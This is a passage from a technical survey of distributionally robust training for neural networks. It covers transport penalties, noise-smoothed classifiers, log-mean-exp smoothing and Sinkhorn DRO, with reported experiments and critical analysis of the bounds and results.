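Sinha and colleagues first drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and labelled them by whether their distance from the origin exceeded √2. They removed all points at distances between 1.09 and 1.84, which left a wide gap between the classes and 70% of the data in the inner class. They then trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units using ERM, the fast gradient method (adversarial training with a single step of fixed length up the gradient) and the transport penalty with γ = 2. Since most points lie inside, the more dangerous perturbations push inner points outwards, so a robust boundary should leave room around the inner class on all sides.

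The transport penalty pushed the boundary farther out than the other two methods did. The boundary was nearly symmetric around the origin with ELUs, for which the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data, but it stayed lopsided with ReLUs. The certificate, without its error term, was almost tight near ρ̂.

The next test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network with ELUs. They set γ to 0.04 times the average length of an image vector, or about 0.37, and found the inner problem strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For comparison, they trained networks by ERM, the fast gradient method, its iterated version and PGD. The three adversarial methods used Euclidean perturbations with a radius of √ρ̂, and every iterative method took 15 ascent steps. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long to run as ERM, similar to other adversarial training.

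All five networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. Under PGD attacks that limited either the Euclidean size of the perturbation or the change to each pixel, all the adversarial methods had lower error than ERM, and the transport penalty had the lowest. The single-step and iterated fast gradient attacks gave the same ranking. The training problems still differ at the matched radius, because only the transport penalty lets some examples move farther than √ρ̂.

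Penalised attacks moved the test images least on the network trained with the transport penalty. At the same attack penalty, the average transport cost differed by orders of magnitude between training methods. A short movement means that the loss has a small gradient near the original image. A small gradient helps against attacks that follow the gradient, and the certificate supports this robustness wherever the inner problem is concave.

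Larger budgets removed most of the advantage. Halving γ to 0.02 times the average image length made strong concavity fail for more than 10% of the data, and the differences between methods became less apparent. In another comparison, the rival methods trained directly against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Training with the transport penalty matched them when the training budget was small. With a large budget, it did better on clean images and under imperceptible attacks but worse under large attacks, especially per-pixel ones. Lowering γ further also brought diminishing gains against a fixed attack.

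They also tried a transport cost based on the largest pixel change. Subtracting that cost doesn't add curvature in every direction, so the theorem doesn't apply. They instead used a heuristic search that alternates a gradient step on the loss with an exact step on the penalty, and got similar results.

The last experiment was in reinforcement learning, where an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 time steps. During training, the program replaced each next state with a less rewarding one, subject to a transport penalty. They then changed the physics and ran 1,000 trials in each setting:

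| Environment | Mean steps, ordinary agent | Mean steps, robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents reached the limit of 400 with a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity. The robust agent also learned faster in the unchanged environment, perhaps because the perturbations made it explore more. The differences are large, but the agent stored its estimates in a table of 30 angles by 15 angular speeds instead of a neural network, so the experiment supports training against worse transitions in general but doesn't test the convergence theorem for deep networks.

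### Adding noise so that ReLU networks qualify

Replacing ReLUs changes the network. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, keep the ReLUs and add Gaussian noise to the input during both training and prediction. The expected loss under noise is smooth even when the loss has kinks. For the loss |z|, noise with standard deviation σ rounds off the corner at zero, and the curvature of the expected loss is at most about 0.8/σ. When this expected loss replaces |z| in |z| − γz²/2, the two peaks merge into one if γ exceeds that bound.

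Their surrogate moves each example to the point that is worst on average over the noise ξ:

ψ_σ(θ; z₀) = max over z of E[ℓ(θ; z + ξ) − γ·c(z + ξ, z₀)]

For every γ, the average of this surrogate plus γρ is an upper bound on the expected loss under any distribution that includes the noise and lies within ρ of the original data. If the loss stays between 0 and M, its average over the noise is smooth in the input with constant 2M/σ², so the search for perturbations is strongly concave for γ above 2M/σ². The printed proof omits a factor of m when it averages the squared length of the noise, but the result still holds because the curvature along any single direction is at most 0.48M/σ². If the loss is also smooth in θ, training converges at the same 1/√T rate as before.

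In training, Yang and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over N draws of noise. They usually use four ascent steps with N = 4, so each update needs 16 input gradients and four weight gradients per example, compared with one weight gradient for ERM.

With σ = 0.1, the condition requires γ to be at least 200M, but the experiments used values from 0.25 to 5. They trained on cross-entropy, which has no upper limit and is already 2.3 for a uniform guess among ten classes. Even with M = 2.3, the sharper curvature bound and the faster-curving squared distance, γ would have to be about 56. The actual expected loss may be much smoother than these bounds guarantee, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

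The noise also counts toward the transport budget. Under squared distance, it adds mσ² to the transport cost of every example, which for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1 is 3072 × 0.01 ≈ 31. Yang and colleagues report a radius of 0.92 for one of these networks, or 0.85 when squared. Their formula for the radius includes the noise, but the reported figure must leave it out. Otherwise, no distribution with this much noise would lie within that radius of a single image, and the bound would apply to nothing.

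This affects their claim that noise gives a tighter guarantee. They prove that the worst case over noisy distributions within ρ is no larger than the worst case over all distributions within ρ. That must be true, since the noisy distributions are a subset. The noise also uses up most of ρ. They also prove that the noisy surrogate bound is no larger than the worst-case risk of the network without noise, but the proof assumes that the penalised loss was already concave, so it doesn't cover the ReLU networks that needed the noise.

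### What the noisy networks achieved

Yang and colleagues compared noisy training with the original transport penalty on ELU networks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On all three datasets, noisy training gave higher accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at every γ they tried. Keeping the ReLUs raised accuracy under attack further. On CIFAR-10 at an attack radius of 1, a ReLU network kept 64.7% accuracy and an ELU network 54.7%, with nearly equal accuracy on clean images.

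They also compared noisy training with PGD training, TRADES and SmoothAdv. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images, and SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples for a noisy classifier. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then under a 20-step PGD attack. Each column uses separate networks, whose training budgets match the attack radius r.

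| Training method | r = 0.40 | r = 0.92 | r = 1.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 91.9 / 33.5 | 91.9 / 0.9 | 91.5 / 0.0 |
| TRADES | 84.7 / 67.4 | 79.5 / 50.4 | 75.9 / 36.7 |
| SmoothAdv | 85.3 / 69.2 | 80.1 / 48.7 | 74.2 / 31.7 |
| Noise with transport penalty | 88.1 / 73.4 | 85.4 / 66.9 | 80.2 / 76.2 |

On Tiny ImageNet at r = 0.92, the noisy method was 45.9% accurate under attack, compared with 34.9% for TRADES. On MNIST, most methods were within about a percentage point of each other.

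Some of these figures are hard to believe. PGD training with a radius of 1.53 should lower clean accuracy and give some robustness, yet this network scored 91.5% on clean images and 0% under attack, which suggests that the baseline wasn't trained properly. The noisy method did better under the largest attack than under the smallest, and its accuracy at r = 1.53 was only four points below its clean accuracy.

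Another experiment raises a similar doubt. With eight ascent steps and σ = 0.12, using one noise draw instead of four raised accuracy at radius 1 from 62.5% to 80.5%. A worse estimate of the average over noise shouldn't help this much. Training may have produced a network on which PGD fails to find the harmful perturbations.

In checks by Yang and colleagues, a 100-step attack lowered the 66.9% at r = 0.92 only to 66.7%. Perturbations computed on other networks did less damage than direct attacks, which is some evidence that the gradients of the noisy network are useful to an attacker. But all these attacks were versions of PGD. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, some of which do not use gradients, as a useful benchmark for pointwise robustness. A test of that kind would help settle the matter.

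Accuracy also depends on the amount of noise, σ. At γ = 1.5 and radius 1, it was 42.6% with σ = 0.05, 64.7% with σ = 0.1 and 56.4% with σ = 0.2. In a separate series, raising σ from 0.12 to 0.5 reduced clean accuracy from 84.6% to 71.9%. A larger σ helps in theory because it makes the search concave at a smaller γ, but a network can't classify images that the noise has blurred too much.

Noise can also support guarantees that don't require a concave search. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) randomise the input within a space of transformations and bound the model's accuracy, rather than its loss, under Wasserstein shifts. A later section covers randomised smoothing, which uses similar noise to certify single predictions.

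### Later attacks

In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked the MNIST models of Sinha and colleagues. They first multiplied every pixel of each test image by a number near 1 and added a number near 0, which slightly changed the contrast and added a grey background. The models still classified nearly all of these images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and found that small perturbations now succeeded. They report very similar results for networks trained with PGD and for another method with provable guarantees.

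The attack doesn't contradict the certificate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it goes beyond the perturbations that adversarial training is meant to resist. A change that looks slight can be large in Euclidean distance. Adding 0.05 to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image moves it by 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, while the MNIST radii in Yang and colleagues' experiments ranged from 0.21 to 0.84. The result still shows how little a small Wasserstein ball around the training data covers, even on simple images.

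Attacks that share a budget across examples have also become stronger. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* measures robustness with 20 steps of W-PGD, a version of PGD for Wasserstein budgets. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) finds that applying W-PGD directly can miss many errors. On one CIFAR-100 network with 73.9% clean accuracy, direct W-PGD of order 2 reduced accuracy to 24.6%, while the strongest of the newer attacks reduced it to 14.7%. That network was trained with a different method, so the figures don't measure the effect of the transport penalty, but they suggest caution about robustness results based on 15 or 20 steps of a single attack.

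## Replacing the worst perturbation with a weighted average

The transport penalty makes the search for the worst perturbation easier, but its guarantee covers only small movements and losses that are smooth in the input. Piat and colleagues avoid the search by replacing the largest loss near an example with an average of the loss over all nearby perturbations, giving more weight to those with higher loss. This requires no concavity, so it applies to a ball of any radius.

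Their target is the pointwise robust risk, in which each example has its own ball. For one example z, the quantity to approximate is

g(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ; z + δ)

### From a maximum to a weighted average

The first step lets the adversary choose a probability distribution Q over the ball instead of a single perturbation. The expected loss under Q cannot exceed the highest loss in the ball, and it equals the highest loss when Q puts all its probability on a worst perturbation. Therefore

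g(θ) = max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z + δ)]

The expected loss is linear in Q, so every local maximum is also a global maximum. But Q ranges over an infinite-dimensional space, and the best Q still puts all its probability on the worst perturbation, which is unknown. The function g also still has kinks.

The second step subtracts τ times the KL divergence of Q from the uniform distribution U on the ball:

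g_τ(θ) = max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z + δ)] − τ·KL(Q, U) }

The uniform distribution gives each point probability zero, so any Q that puts positive probability on a single point has infinite divergence. The adversary must therefore spread out its perturbations, and a larger τ makes it spread them more evenly.

This problem has an exact solution. Let W be the distribution whose density relative to U is

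w(δ) = exp(ℓ(θ; z + δ)/τ) / E_U[exp(ℓ/τ)]

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives ℓ = τ·log w + τ·log E_U[exp(ℓ/τ)]. Substituting this for the loss in the penalised problem gives, for every Q with finite divergence,

E_Q[ℓ] − τ·KL(Q, U) = τ·log E_U[exp(ℓ/τ)] − τ·KL(Q, W)

Only the last term depends on Q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The best Q is therefore W, and

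g_τ(θ) = τ·log E_U[exp(ℓ(θ; z + δ)/τ)]

This is the log-mean-exp of the losses in the ball. It lies between their average and their maximum, g, and rises toward g as τ falls toward zero. For very large τ it approaches the average, so training with it amounts to adding uniform random noise to the inputs.

The chain rule gives the gradient:

∇g_τ(θ) = E_U[w(δ)·∇ℓ(θ; z + δ)]

The gradient of the smoothed objective is a weighted average of ordinary loss gradients at perturbed inputs, with softmax weights proportional to exp(loss/τ). Computing it requires no ascent steps and no gradients with respect to the input.

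Suppose the ball contains only four perturbations, with losses 1, 2, 2 and 4. Their mean is 2.25 and their maximum is 4. At τ = 1 the weights are about 0.04, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.76. The weighted average of the losses is 3.48, the KL penalty is 0.59, and the surrogate is the difference, 2.89. At τ = 0.1 almost all the weight falls on the last perturbation and the surrogate is 3.86.

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, extend the construction to other φ-divergences. With half the chi-squared divergence, each perturbation's weight is proportional to how far its loss exceeds a threshold, and those with losses below it get no weight. In the example at τ = 1, the threshold is 4/3, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the surrogate is 2.83. A short bisection search finds the threshold. Wang and colleagues describe this version as more stable at small τ,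 where the exponentials can cause numerical errors, and they recommend either version. Another of their penalties gives a plain average over the worst fraction α of the perturbations. With α fixed, that average doesn't approach the maximum, no matter how small the penalty weight is.

### Accuracy costs smoothness

The kinked example of an earlier section had loss θu with u either −1 or 1, so its worst-case loss was |θ|. Log-mean-exp turns this into

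τ·log((exp(θ/τ) + exp(−θ/τ))/2) = τ·log cosh(θ/τ)

The surrogate's slope is tanh(θ/τ), which passes continuously through zero instead of jumping from −1 to 1 as the slope of |θ| does. The surrogate is never more than τ·log 2 below |θ|. Its curvature is greatest at θ = 0, where it equals 1/τ. Halving τ therefore halves the largest gap and doubles the largest curvature.

The surrogate's curvature limits the step size. On |θ|, gradient descent with steps of 0.1 never settled. On the surrogate with τ = 0.1, the same step size and starting point of 0.25 take θ to 0.151, 0.061, 0.006 and then almost exactly zero. With τ = 0.01, the curvature at zero is 100, and θ again alternates between about 0.05 and −0.05 with steps of 0.1. A smaller step would fix this but slow the descent.

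The same thing happens for general losses. Liu and colleagues prove that the surrogate is smooth in θ with constant L_θθ + 2G²/τ, where L_θθ is the smoothness constant of the loss in θ and G is the largest norm of its gradient in θ. Where second derivatives exist, the curvature of the surrogate in any direction is the weighted average curvature of the losses plus 1/τ times the weighted variance of their slopes. That variance is large near a kink, where perturbations with very different gradients each have substantial weight. The number of gradient steps in the standard convergence bound is proportional to the smoothness constant, so the number of steps grows like 1/τ when τ is small.

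### The smoothing error

For τ up to 1 and a loss that changes by at most K per unit of distance in the input, Piat and colleagues prove that

g(θ) − h(τ) ≤ g_τ(θ) ≤ g(θ), where h(τ) = m·τ·log(1/τ) + 2K·r·τ

The proof shrinks the ball by a factor of τ towards a worst perturbation. The small copy stays inside the ball, because the ball is convex, and it takes up a fraction τᵐ of the volume. Every point in the copy is within 2rτ of the worst perturbation, so the loss there is at least g − 2Krτ. The average of exp(ℓ/τ) is therefore at least τᵐ·exp((g − 2Krτ)/τ), and τ times the logarithm of this bound is g − h(τ).

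The factor m reflects an error that actually grows with dimension. Suppose each of m coordinates ranges from −1 to 1 and the loss is their mean, so that its maximum is 1. For small τ, the surrogate falls below this maximum by about m·τ·log(2/(mτ)). At τ = 0.01, the gap is 0.05 with one coordinate and 0.26 with eight, within the bounds of 0.07 and 0.39 given by h(τ). Higher dimensions therefore require a smaller τ for the same accuracy, even when the integral over the ball is exact.

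If θ is restricted to a closed, bounded set, the minimum of the surrogate risk approaches the minimum of the pointwise robust risk as τ goes to zero. Any limit of the surrogate's minimisers then minimises the pointwise robust risk. This result covers only global minimisers, which gradient training may not find, so it also matters whether the gradients converge.

At a fixed θ, ∇g_τ(θ) gets arbitrarily close to the set of Clarke gradients of g at θ as τ goes to 0. Piat and colleagues state that the distance shrinks uniformly over θ, but their proof treats one θ at a time, and the uniform claim fails when g has a kink. For example, if the loss is θu with u between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is again |θ|. At θ = τ, the slope of the surrogate is 0.31 for every τ, while the slope of |θ| is 1, so the error there stays at 0.69 however small τ is.

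Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, observes that no uniform bound of this kind can hold in general when the limit has kinks, and proves a weaker version. For any tolerance, once τ is small enough, each gradient of the surrogate is within that tolerance of a Clarke gradient of the original at some nearby point. In the example, 0.31 is a Clarke gradient of |θ| at zero, which is only τ away. Stationary points of the surrogate therefore lie close to Clarke stationary points of the original. Under further conditions, including a squared-distance transport cost, the tolerance can shrink like √(τ·log(1/τ)).

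### The sampling error

Nobody can compute the average over the ball exactly for a deep network. Piat and colleagues draw N perturbations uniformly from it and use

ĝ_τ(θ) = τ·log((1/N) Σ exp(ℓ(θ; z + δⱼ)/τ))

Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest loss that can occur. They prove that the expected distance between ĝ_τ(θ) and g_τ(θ) is at most

τ·exp(R/τ)/√N

An average of N independent draws has an error of order 1/√N. Here the averaged quantities can differ by a factor of exp(R/τ), so a few rare, huge values can dominate the average. The corresponding error bound for the gradient is 2G·exp(R/τ)/√N.

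Decreasing τ therefore reduces the bound on the smoothing error but increases the bound on the sampling error. The table is for one input dimension, R = 1, and a loss that changes by at most 1 across the ball.

| τ | Bound on the smoothing error | Draws that bring the sampling bound to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 88,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ |

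These are upper bounds, and many losses need far fewer draws. With any number of draws, the error can't exceed R, because ĝ_τ lies between the smallest and largest sampled losses.

For both bounds to go to zero, τ has to fall very slowly as N grows. With τ = 1/(κ·log N), the factor exp(R/τ) equals N to the power κR, so the sampling bound vanishes if κR is below one half, which means τ must stay above 2R/log N. For R = 1, this lower limit is 0.145 with 10⁶ draws and 0.072 with 10¹², so squaring the number of draws only halves it. Reaching τ = 0.01 would take about 10⁸⁷ draws. With this choice of τ, the bound on the total error shrinks like log log N/log N.

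That schedule also requires knowing R in advance. Piat and colleagues offer the alternative τ = c/log log N, which works for any R because exp(R/τ) is then only a power of log N. But with c = 1, increasing N from a million draws to a trillion lowers τ only from 0.38 to 0.30.

Sampling also biases the surrogate downwards, because the logarithm of a noisy average tends to be too low. In the four-loss example at τ = 1, the expected value of ĝ_τ is 2.25 with one draw and 2.50 with two, compared with 2.89 for the exact surrogate. With one draw the softmax weight is always 1, so the method trains on uniform noise whatever τ is. Smoothing also lowers the value, so both errors make the network look more robust than it is. The transport penalty, by contrast, gives an upper bound when its inner search is exact.

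For a fixed τ, ĝ_τ converges to g_τ at a rate of 1/√N, much faster than the N^(−1/m) rate at which random search converges to g. But ĝ_τ never exceeds the largest sampled loss, so it is never closer to the true maximum g than random search with the same draws, and on the hardest losses it can't approach g faster than the N^(−1/m) rate.

Smoothing improves the gradient by averaging over every draw, with softmax weights that change gradually. Random search uses only the gradient at the worst draw, so it switches abruptly when another draw becomes the worst. If τ is much smaller than the gap between the two highest sampled losses, nearly all the softmax weight falls on one draw and the two methods give nearly the same gradient.

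### The effect of dimension

Suppose that the loss is 1 on a small ball inside the perturbation ball, with a tenth of its radius, and 0 everywhere else. A steep but continuous edge would change little. The small ball takes up a fraction 10^(−m) of the volume, so uniform sampling needs about 10⁸ draws on average to hit it once when m = 8, and 10³⁰⁷² when m = 3072, as for a CIFAR-10 image. If no draw lands in the small ball, ĝ_τ is zero at every τ.

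The exact surrogate can miss the peak too. With m = 8, its value is about 0.00002 at τ = 0.1 and 0.63 at τ = 0.02. The peak starts to affect the surrogate noticeably when τ falls below about 1/(m·log 10), which is 0.054 for m = 8 and 0.00014 for m = 3072. Le gives a general form of this effect. If v is the probability that a random draw has a loss within ε of the maximum, then perturbations with losses more than 2ε below the maximum receive at most exp(−ε/τ)/v of the softmax weight. When v is 10^(−m), this bound is useful only if τ is below ε/(m·log 10).

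An isolated peak is hard for gradient ascent as well, because the loss around it is flat. A linear loss is easy for gradient ascent but still hard for the weighted average. Wang and colleagues show what the surrogate becomes as r and τ both shrink. If τ shrinks faster than r, it approaches the ordinary loss plus r times the length of the loss gradient in the input, ‖∇_z ℓ‖, which is also the effect of the worst small perturbation. If τ shrinks more slowly than r, the added term depends on the variance of the slope along random perturbations. For a Euclidean ball it is

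(r·‖∇_z ℓ‖)² / (2τ(m + 2))

Suppose an image's loss is linear in the input and the worst perturbation raises it by 1. At τ = 0.1 and m = 3072, the exact surrogate raises it by only 0.0016, for the same reason random search does badly on linear losses. Training would then differ little from ERM. Getting half of the worst-case increase requires τ ≈ 0.0002, at which the factor exp(R/τ) in the sampling bound exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

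A better way of drawing perturbations could reduce the sampling error. Piat and colleagues suggest Langevin diffusion, which follows the gradient with added noise. Liu and colleagues show how to estimate the gradient well from an approximate maximiser of the loss, but finding one requires the search that smoothing was meant to avoid.

### The step from the Wasserstein ball to separate balls

Everything so far approximates the pointwise robust risk. Piat and colleagues set out to solve Wasserstein DRO, in which the examples share a budget, and they justify the change of target with a bound. Take a Wasserstein ball of finite order and radius r, defined with the root, and compare its worst-case risk with the pointwise risk at the same radius. For a loss that changes by at most K per unit of distance,

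0 ≤ worst-case risk − pointwise robust risk ≤ K·r

The lower bound holds because moving each example by at most r keeps the distribution inside the Wasserstein ball. The upper bound follows from the familiar bound, the average loss plus Kr, by replacing the average loss with the pointwise risk, which is at least as large.

The new bound establishes little. The average loss without any perturbation also lies within Kr of the worst-case risk, so ERM satisfies the same bound. As an upper bound on the worst-case risk, the average loss plus Kr is even tighter than the pointwise risk plus Kr. The perturbation changes the risk by at most Kr, so an approximation could miss the entire effect and still satisfy the bound. Making r smaller doesn't help, because the effect shrinks in proportion.

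The gap can be nearly this large. Suppose that the loss rises with slope a around 1% of the examples and is flat around the rest. With separate budgets, the average loss rises by 0.01·a·r. An order-2 adversary spends the whole budget on the steep examples, moves each by 10r, and raises the average loss by 0.1·a·r. An order-1 adversary can move them by 100r and raise it by a·r, a hundred times the pointwise increase. These ratios stay the same as r goes to zero. (The 100 examples of the first section showed a similar difference for a loss that jumps.)

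For a smooth loss and a small radius, the pointwise increase is about r times the mean length of the input gradient over the examples, and the order-2 increase is about r times the root-mean-square length. If all the gradients have similar lengths, the two increases nearly agree and the pointwise risk is a good substitute. They can differ greatly for a classifier that fits most of its training data with high confidence, because the cross-entropy gradient tends to vanish where the probability of the correct label is close to one.

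The bound therefore shows that the two risks are nearly equal when Kr is small. It doesn't show that a network trained on the pointwise risk solves the Wasserstein problem better than one trained by ERM. Wang and colleagues avoid the gap by starting from the infinite-order Wasserstein ball, for which the pointwise risk is exact.

Another way to avoid it is to smooth the maximum inside the duality formula, as Liu and colleagues and Le do. The objective is then

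γρ + (1/n) Σ τ·log E[exp((ℓ(θ; z) − γ·c(z, zᵢ))/τ)]

where z comes from a fixed distribution over the data space and training minimises over both θ and γ. This approximates the worst-case risk itself. With squared distance as the cost, Le proves that the smoothing error is of order τ·log(1/τ) even for unbounded inputs, provided that γ stays above some positive number. He shows that the best γ does so if the loss grows at least in proportion to the transport cost far from the data, but he warns that this condition may conflict with his other assumptions. A loss with bounded slope fails it under squared distance, since it grows too slowly. Liu and colleagues allow γ to reach zero and assume instead that the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are.

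## Adding entropy to the transport distance

The last formula of the previous section keeps the Wasserstein ball and smooths the maximum inside its dual, with a temperature τ that can go to zero. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) instead adds entropy to the transport distance that defines the ball. The resulting dual looks almost the same, but it is the exact worst-case risk over a new ambiguity set.

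### The Sinkhorn ball and its dual

A transport plan sends each training example zᵢ to a distribution Pᵢ of destinations. The Wasserstein distance counts only the average cost of the moves. The Sinkhorn distance, which Cuturi introduced in 2013 to make transport problems faster to solve, also penalises plans that concentrate the destinations. It is the smallest value, over all plans that produce the target distribution, of

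(1/n) Σ { E_Pᵢ[c(z, zᵢ)] + ω·KL(Pᵢ, ν) }

Here ω is the entropy weight, and ν is a reference distribution that the user chooses, such as a broad Gaussian. The Sinkhorn ball contains every distribution within distance ρ of the training data.

To find the worst-case risk, attach a multiplier γ to the budget. For each example, the adversary then maximises the expected value of ℓ − γc minus γω times the KL divergence from ν. The previous section solved this type of problem, and the answer is a log-mean-exp with temperature γω. The worst-case risk is therefore

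min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + (1/n) Σ γω·log E_ν[exp((ℓ(θ; z) − γ·c(z, zᵢ))/(γω))] }

Wang and colleagues prove this equality under mild conditions on the cost. The loss only has to be measurable, so it can have kinks and many peaks.

The formula becomes easier to interpret after moving the cost into the reference distribution. Let Qᵢ be the distribution whose density relative to ν is proportional to exp(−c(z, zᵢ)/ω). Sending each example to its own Qᵢ is the cheapest plan of all. If b is the part of ρ that remains after paying for that plan, the worst-case risk equals

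min over γ ≥ 0 of { γb + (1/n) Σ γω·log E_Qᵢ[exp(ℓ(θ; z)/(γω))] }

and the adversary's constraint becomes (1/n) Σ KL(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) ≤ b/ω. With the cost ½‖z − zᵢ‖², unbounded inputs and ordinary volume in place of ν, Qᵢ is a Gaussian centred on zᵢ with variance ω in every coordinate. Sinkhorn DRO therefore adds Gaussian noise to every example and lets an adversary reweight the noise, with one KL budget for all the examples.

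If b is zero, the adversary can't reweight anything, and training is ERM on noisy copies of the data. If b is negative, the ball is empty. For CIFAR-10 images and noise with standard deviation 0.1 (ω = 0.01), the ball is empty until ρ reaches about 42.5. Sinkhorn and Wasserstein radii are therefore not comparable.

### A different question from the Wasserstein one

At a fixed γ, the Sinkhorn dual and the smoothed Wasserstein dual are the same function of θ, with τ = γω. In the smoothed dual, τ causes an approximation error that the method should make small, whereas ω is part of the definition of the Sinkhorn problem. Even an exact solution to the Sinkhorn problem therefore depends on ω, and it approaches the Wasserstein solution only if ω goes to zero and ν covers the whole data space.

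A regression with one weight shows the difference. Let the only training example have input 1 and target 1, so the loss is (θx − 1)², and let the adversary move x but not the target. A Wasserstein adversary who can move x by less than 1 leaves the best weight at θ = 1. In the smallest Sinkhorn ball that isn't empty, x is 1 plus noise of variance ω, and the expected loss is

(θ − 1)² + ωθ²

The minimum is at θ = 1/(1 + ω), which is 0.8 for ω = 0.25. Shrinking the ball can't bring θ back to 1, because every distribution in the ball includes the noise.

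Adding entropy also changes the worst distribution. With n training examples, a Wasserstein ball has a worst distribution with at most n + 1 points. In a Sinkhorn ball, the worst distribution spreads each example over the whole region that ν covers, with density proportional to exp((ℓ − γc)/(γω)). Wang and colleagues consider this more realistic when the true distribution is continuous, and argue that it makes the method less conservative.

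It also gives less protection against rare bad inputs. Suppose the loss is 1 on a tiny region beside an example and 0 elsewhere, and the noise lands in that region once in a million draws. A Wasserstein adversary can move the example there using almost none of its transport budget, which raises the loss to 1. A Sinkhorn adversary with a KL budget of 1 can put only about 9.5% of the probability there. Ignoring such a region may be sensible if the concern is random measurement error, but an attacker who can compute gradients will look for these regions.

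Nor does a continuous distribution have to be a realistic one. Most Gaussian perturbations of a photograph look like static. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, raise this problem for outcomes such as demand scenarios and trajectories, where a transport ball can include outcomes that break the structure of the data. They restrict the adversary to distributions that a chosen generative model can produce. They also use a corrected distance,

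S(P, Q) = OT(P, Q) − ½·OT(P, P) − ½·OT(Q, Q)

where OT is the transport cost with an entropy penalty. This distance is zero between a distribution and itself, so the ball can't be empty if the generator can reproduce the starting distribution. For two samples of M points each, it differs from the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance by at most ω·log M.

In their tests, this approach reduced regret in rare inventory situations by 60% and collisions in a navigation task by 50%, compared with decisions based on the original generator. But the adversary now has to search over a generator's weights, which makes its problem non-concave again. Their convergence theorem for the whole procedure also requires a loss that is convex in the decision, so it doesn't extend to training a deep network.

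### Drawing the samples

For a fixed γ, one training step draws an example zᵢ, draws N points from Qᵢ, and averages the loss gradients at those points with softmax weights proportional to exp(ℓ/(γω)). If the cost is half the squared distance, each draw adds Gaussian noise to zᵢ. If the cost is a sum over coordinates, one can sample each coordinate separately. For costs that are other powers of a norm, Wang and colleagues suggest Langevin sampling.

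The exact Sinkhorn risk avoids one weakness of the uniform average over a ball. For a linear loss with slope vector a, and half the squared distance as the transport cost, the worst-case risk is the average loss plus ‖a‖·√(2b). This equals the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball with budget b, in any number of dimensions. The worst-case distribution is the original noise shifted by a distance √(2b) in the direction of a.

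Sampling brings the difficulty back because the noise rarely moves an image far in any particular direction. With ω = 0.01, it moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5 overall, but typically by only 0.1 along any one direction. If the worst distribution lies at a distance of 1, only about one draw in 10²³ gets that far in the right direction. Raising ω to 0.25 increases this to one draw in 44, but the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.5 on pixels between 0 and 1, which hides the picture. The sampled method can therefore represent shifts of at most a few standard deviations of the noise.

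### Reducing the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo

A sampled log-mean-exp is still biased downward when the draws cover the right region, and its gradient is biased too. In the previous section's four-loss example at temperature 1, the expected estimate with four draws is 2.681, while the exact value is 2.892. Once the number of draws is large, doubling it roughly halves the bias, so a small bias requires many draws at every training step.

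Multilevel Monte Carlo gets the bias of a large sample from much smaller ones. It writes the large-sample estimate as the one-draw estimate plus a series of corrections, which here are

2.681 = 2.250 + 0.245 + 0.186

A program estimates the last correction by computing the log-mean-exp of four draws and subtracting the average of the log-mean-exps of each half of the draws. Because both parts use the same draws, most of their random error cancels. The program picks one term of the series at random and divides its estimate of that term by the probability of picking it. It uses one draw with probability 4/7, two with probability 2/7 and four with probability 1/7. The expected result is still 2.681, but the average number of draws is 12/7 instead of 4.

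The saving grows with the sample size. A series that ends at 1,024 draws needs only 5.5 draws on average. The large corrections to the series come up rarely, and dividing them by their small probability magnifies them. For smooth problems, though, the corrections shrink fast enough to keep the variance bounded. The same scheme works for gradients.

### Complexity for convex losses

Wang and colleagues analyse stochastic mirror descent, a version of gradient descent that can measure step lengths in a way suited to the allowed weights. They assume that the loss is convex in θ, lies between 0 and a bound B, and changes by at most a constant per unit of change in θ. For a fixed γ, they count the samples needed to bring the objective within ε of its minimum:

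- With ordinary sample averages, the number grows like ε⁻³, because about ε⁻² steps each need about 1/ε draws to control the bias.
- With multilevel Monte Carlo, it grows like ε⁻², up to logarithmic factors.

The second rate matches the best possible rate for ERM with a convex loss, and neither rate depends on the number of training examples. But the constants depend on the temperature and can be enormous when γω is small compared with B.

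Solving for a chosen radius also requires finding γ. The algorithm compares two values of γ inside an interval, drops the third of the interval beyond the worse one, and repeats. Each comparison requires solving the whole training problem at both values. If B = 1, ω = 0.1 and γ lies between 0.5 and 50, the range that Wang and colleagues use in two experiments, their theorem requires 76 rounds for an accuracy of 0.01. That may be acceptable for a portfolio with 30 assets, but probably not for a large network. They suggest instead fixing γ and tuning it like any other training setting, as Sinha and colleagues do with the transport penalty.

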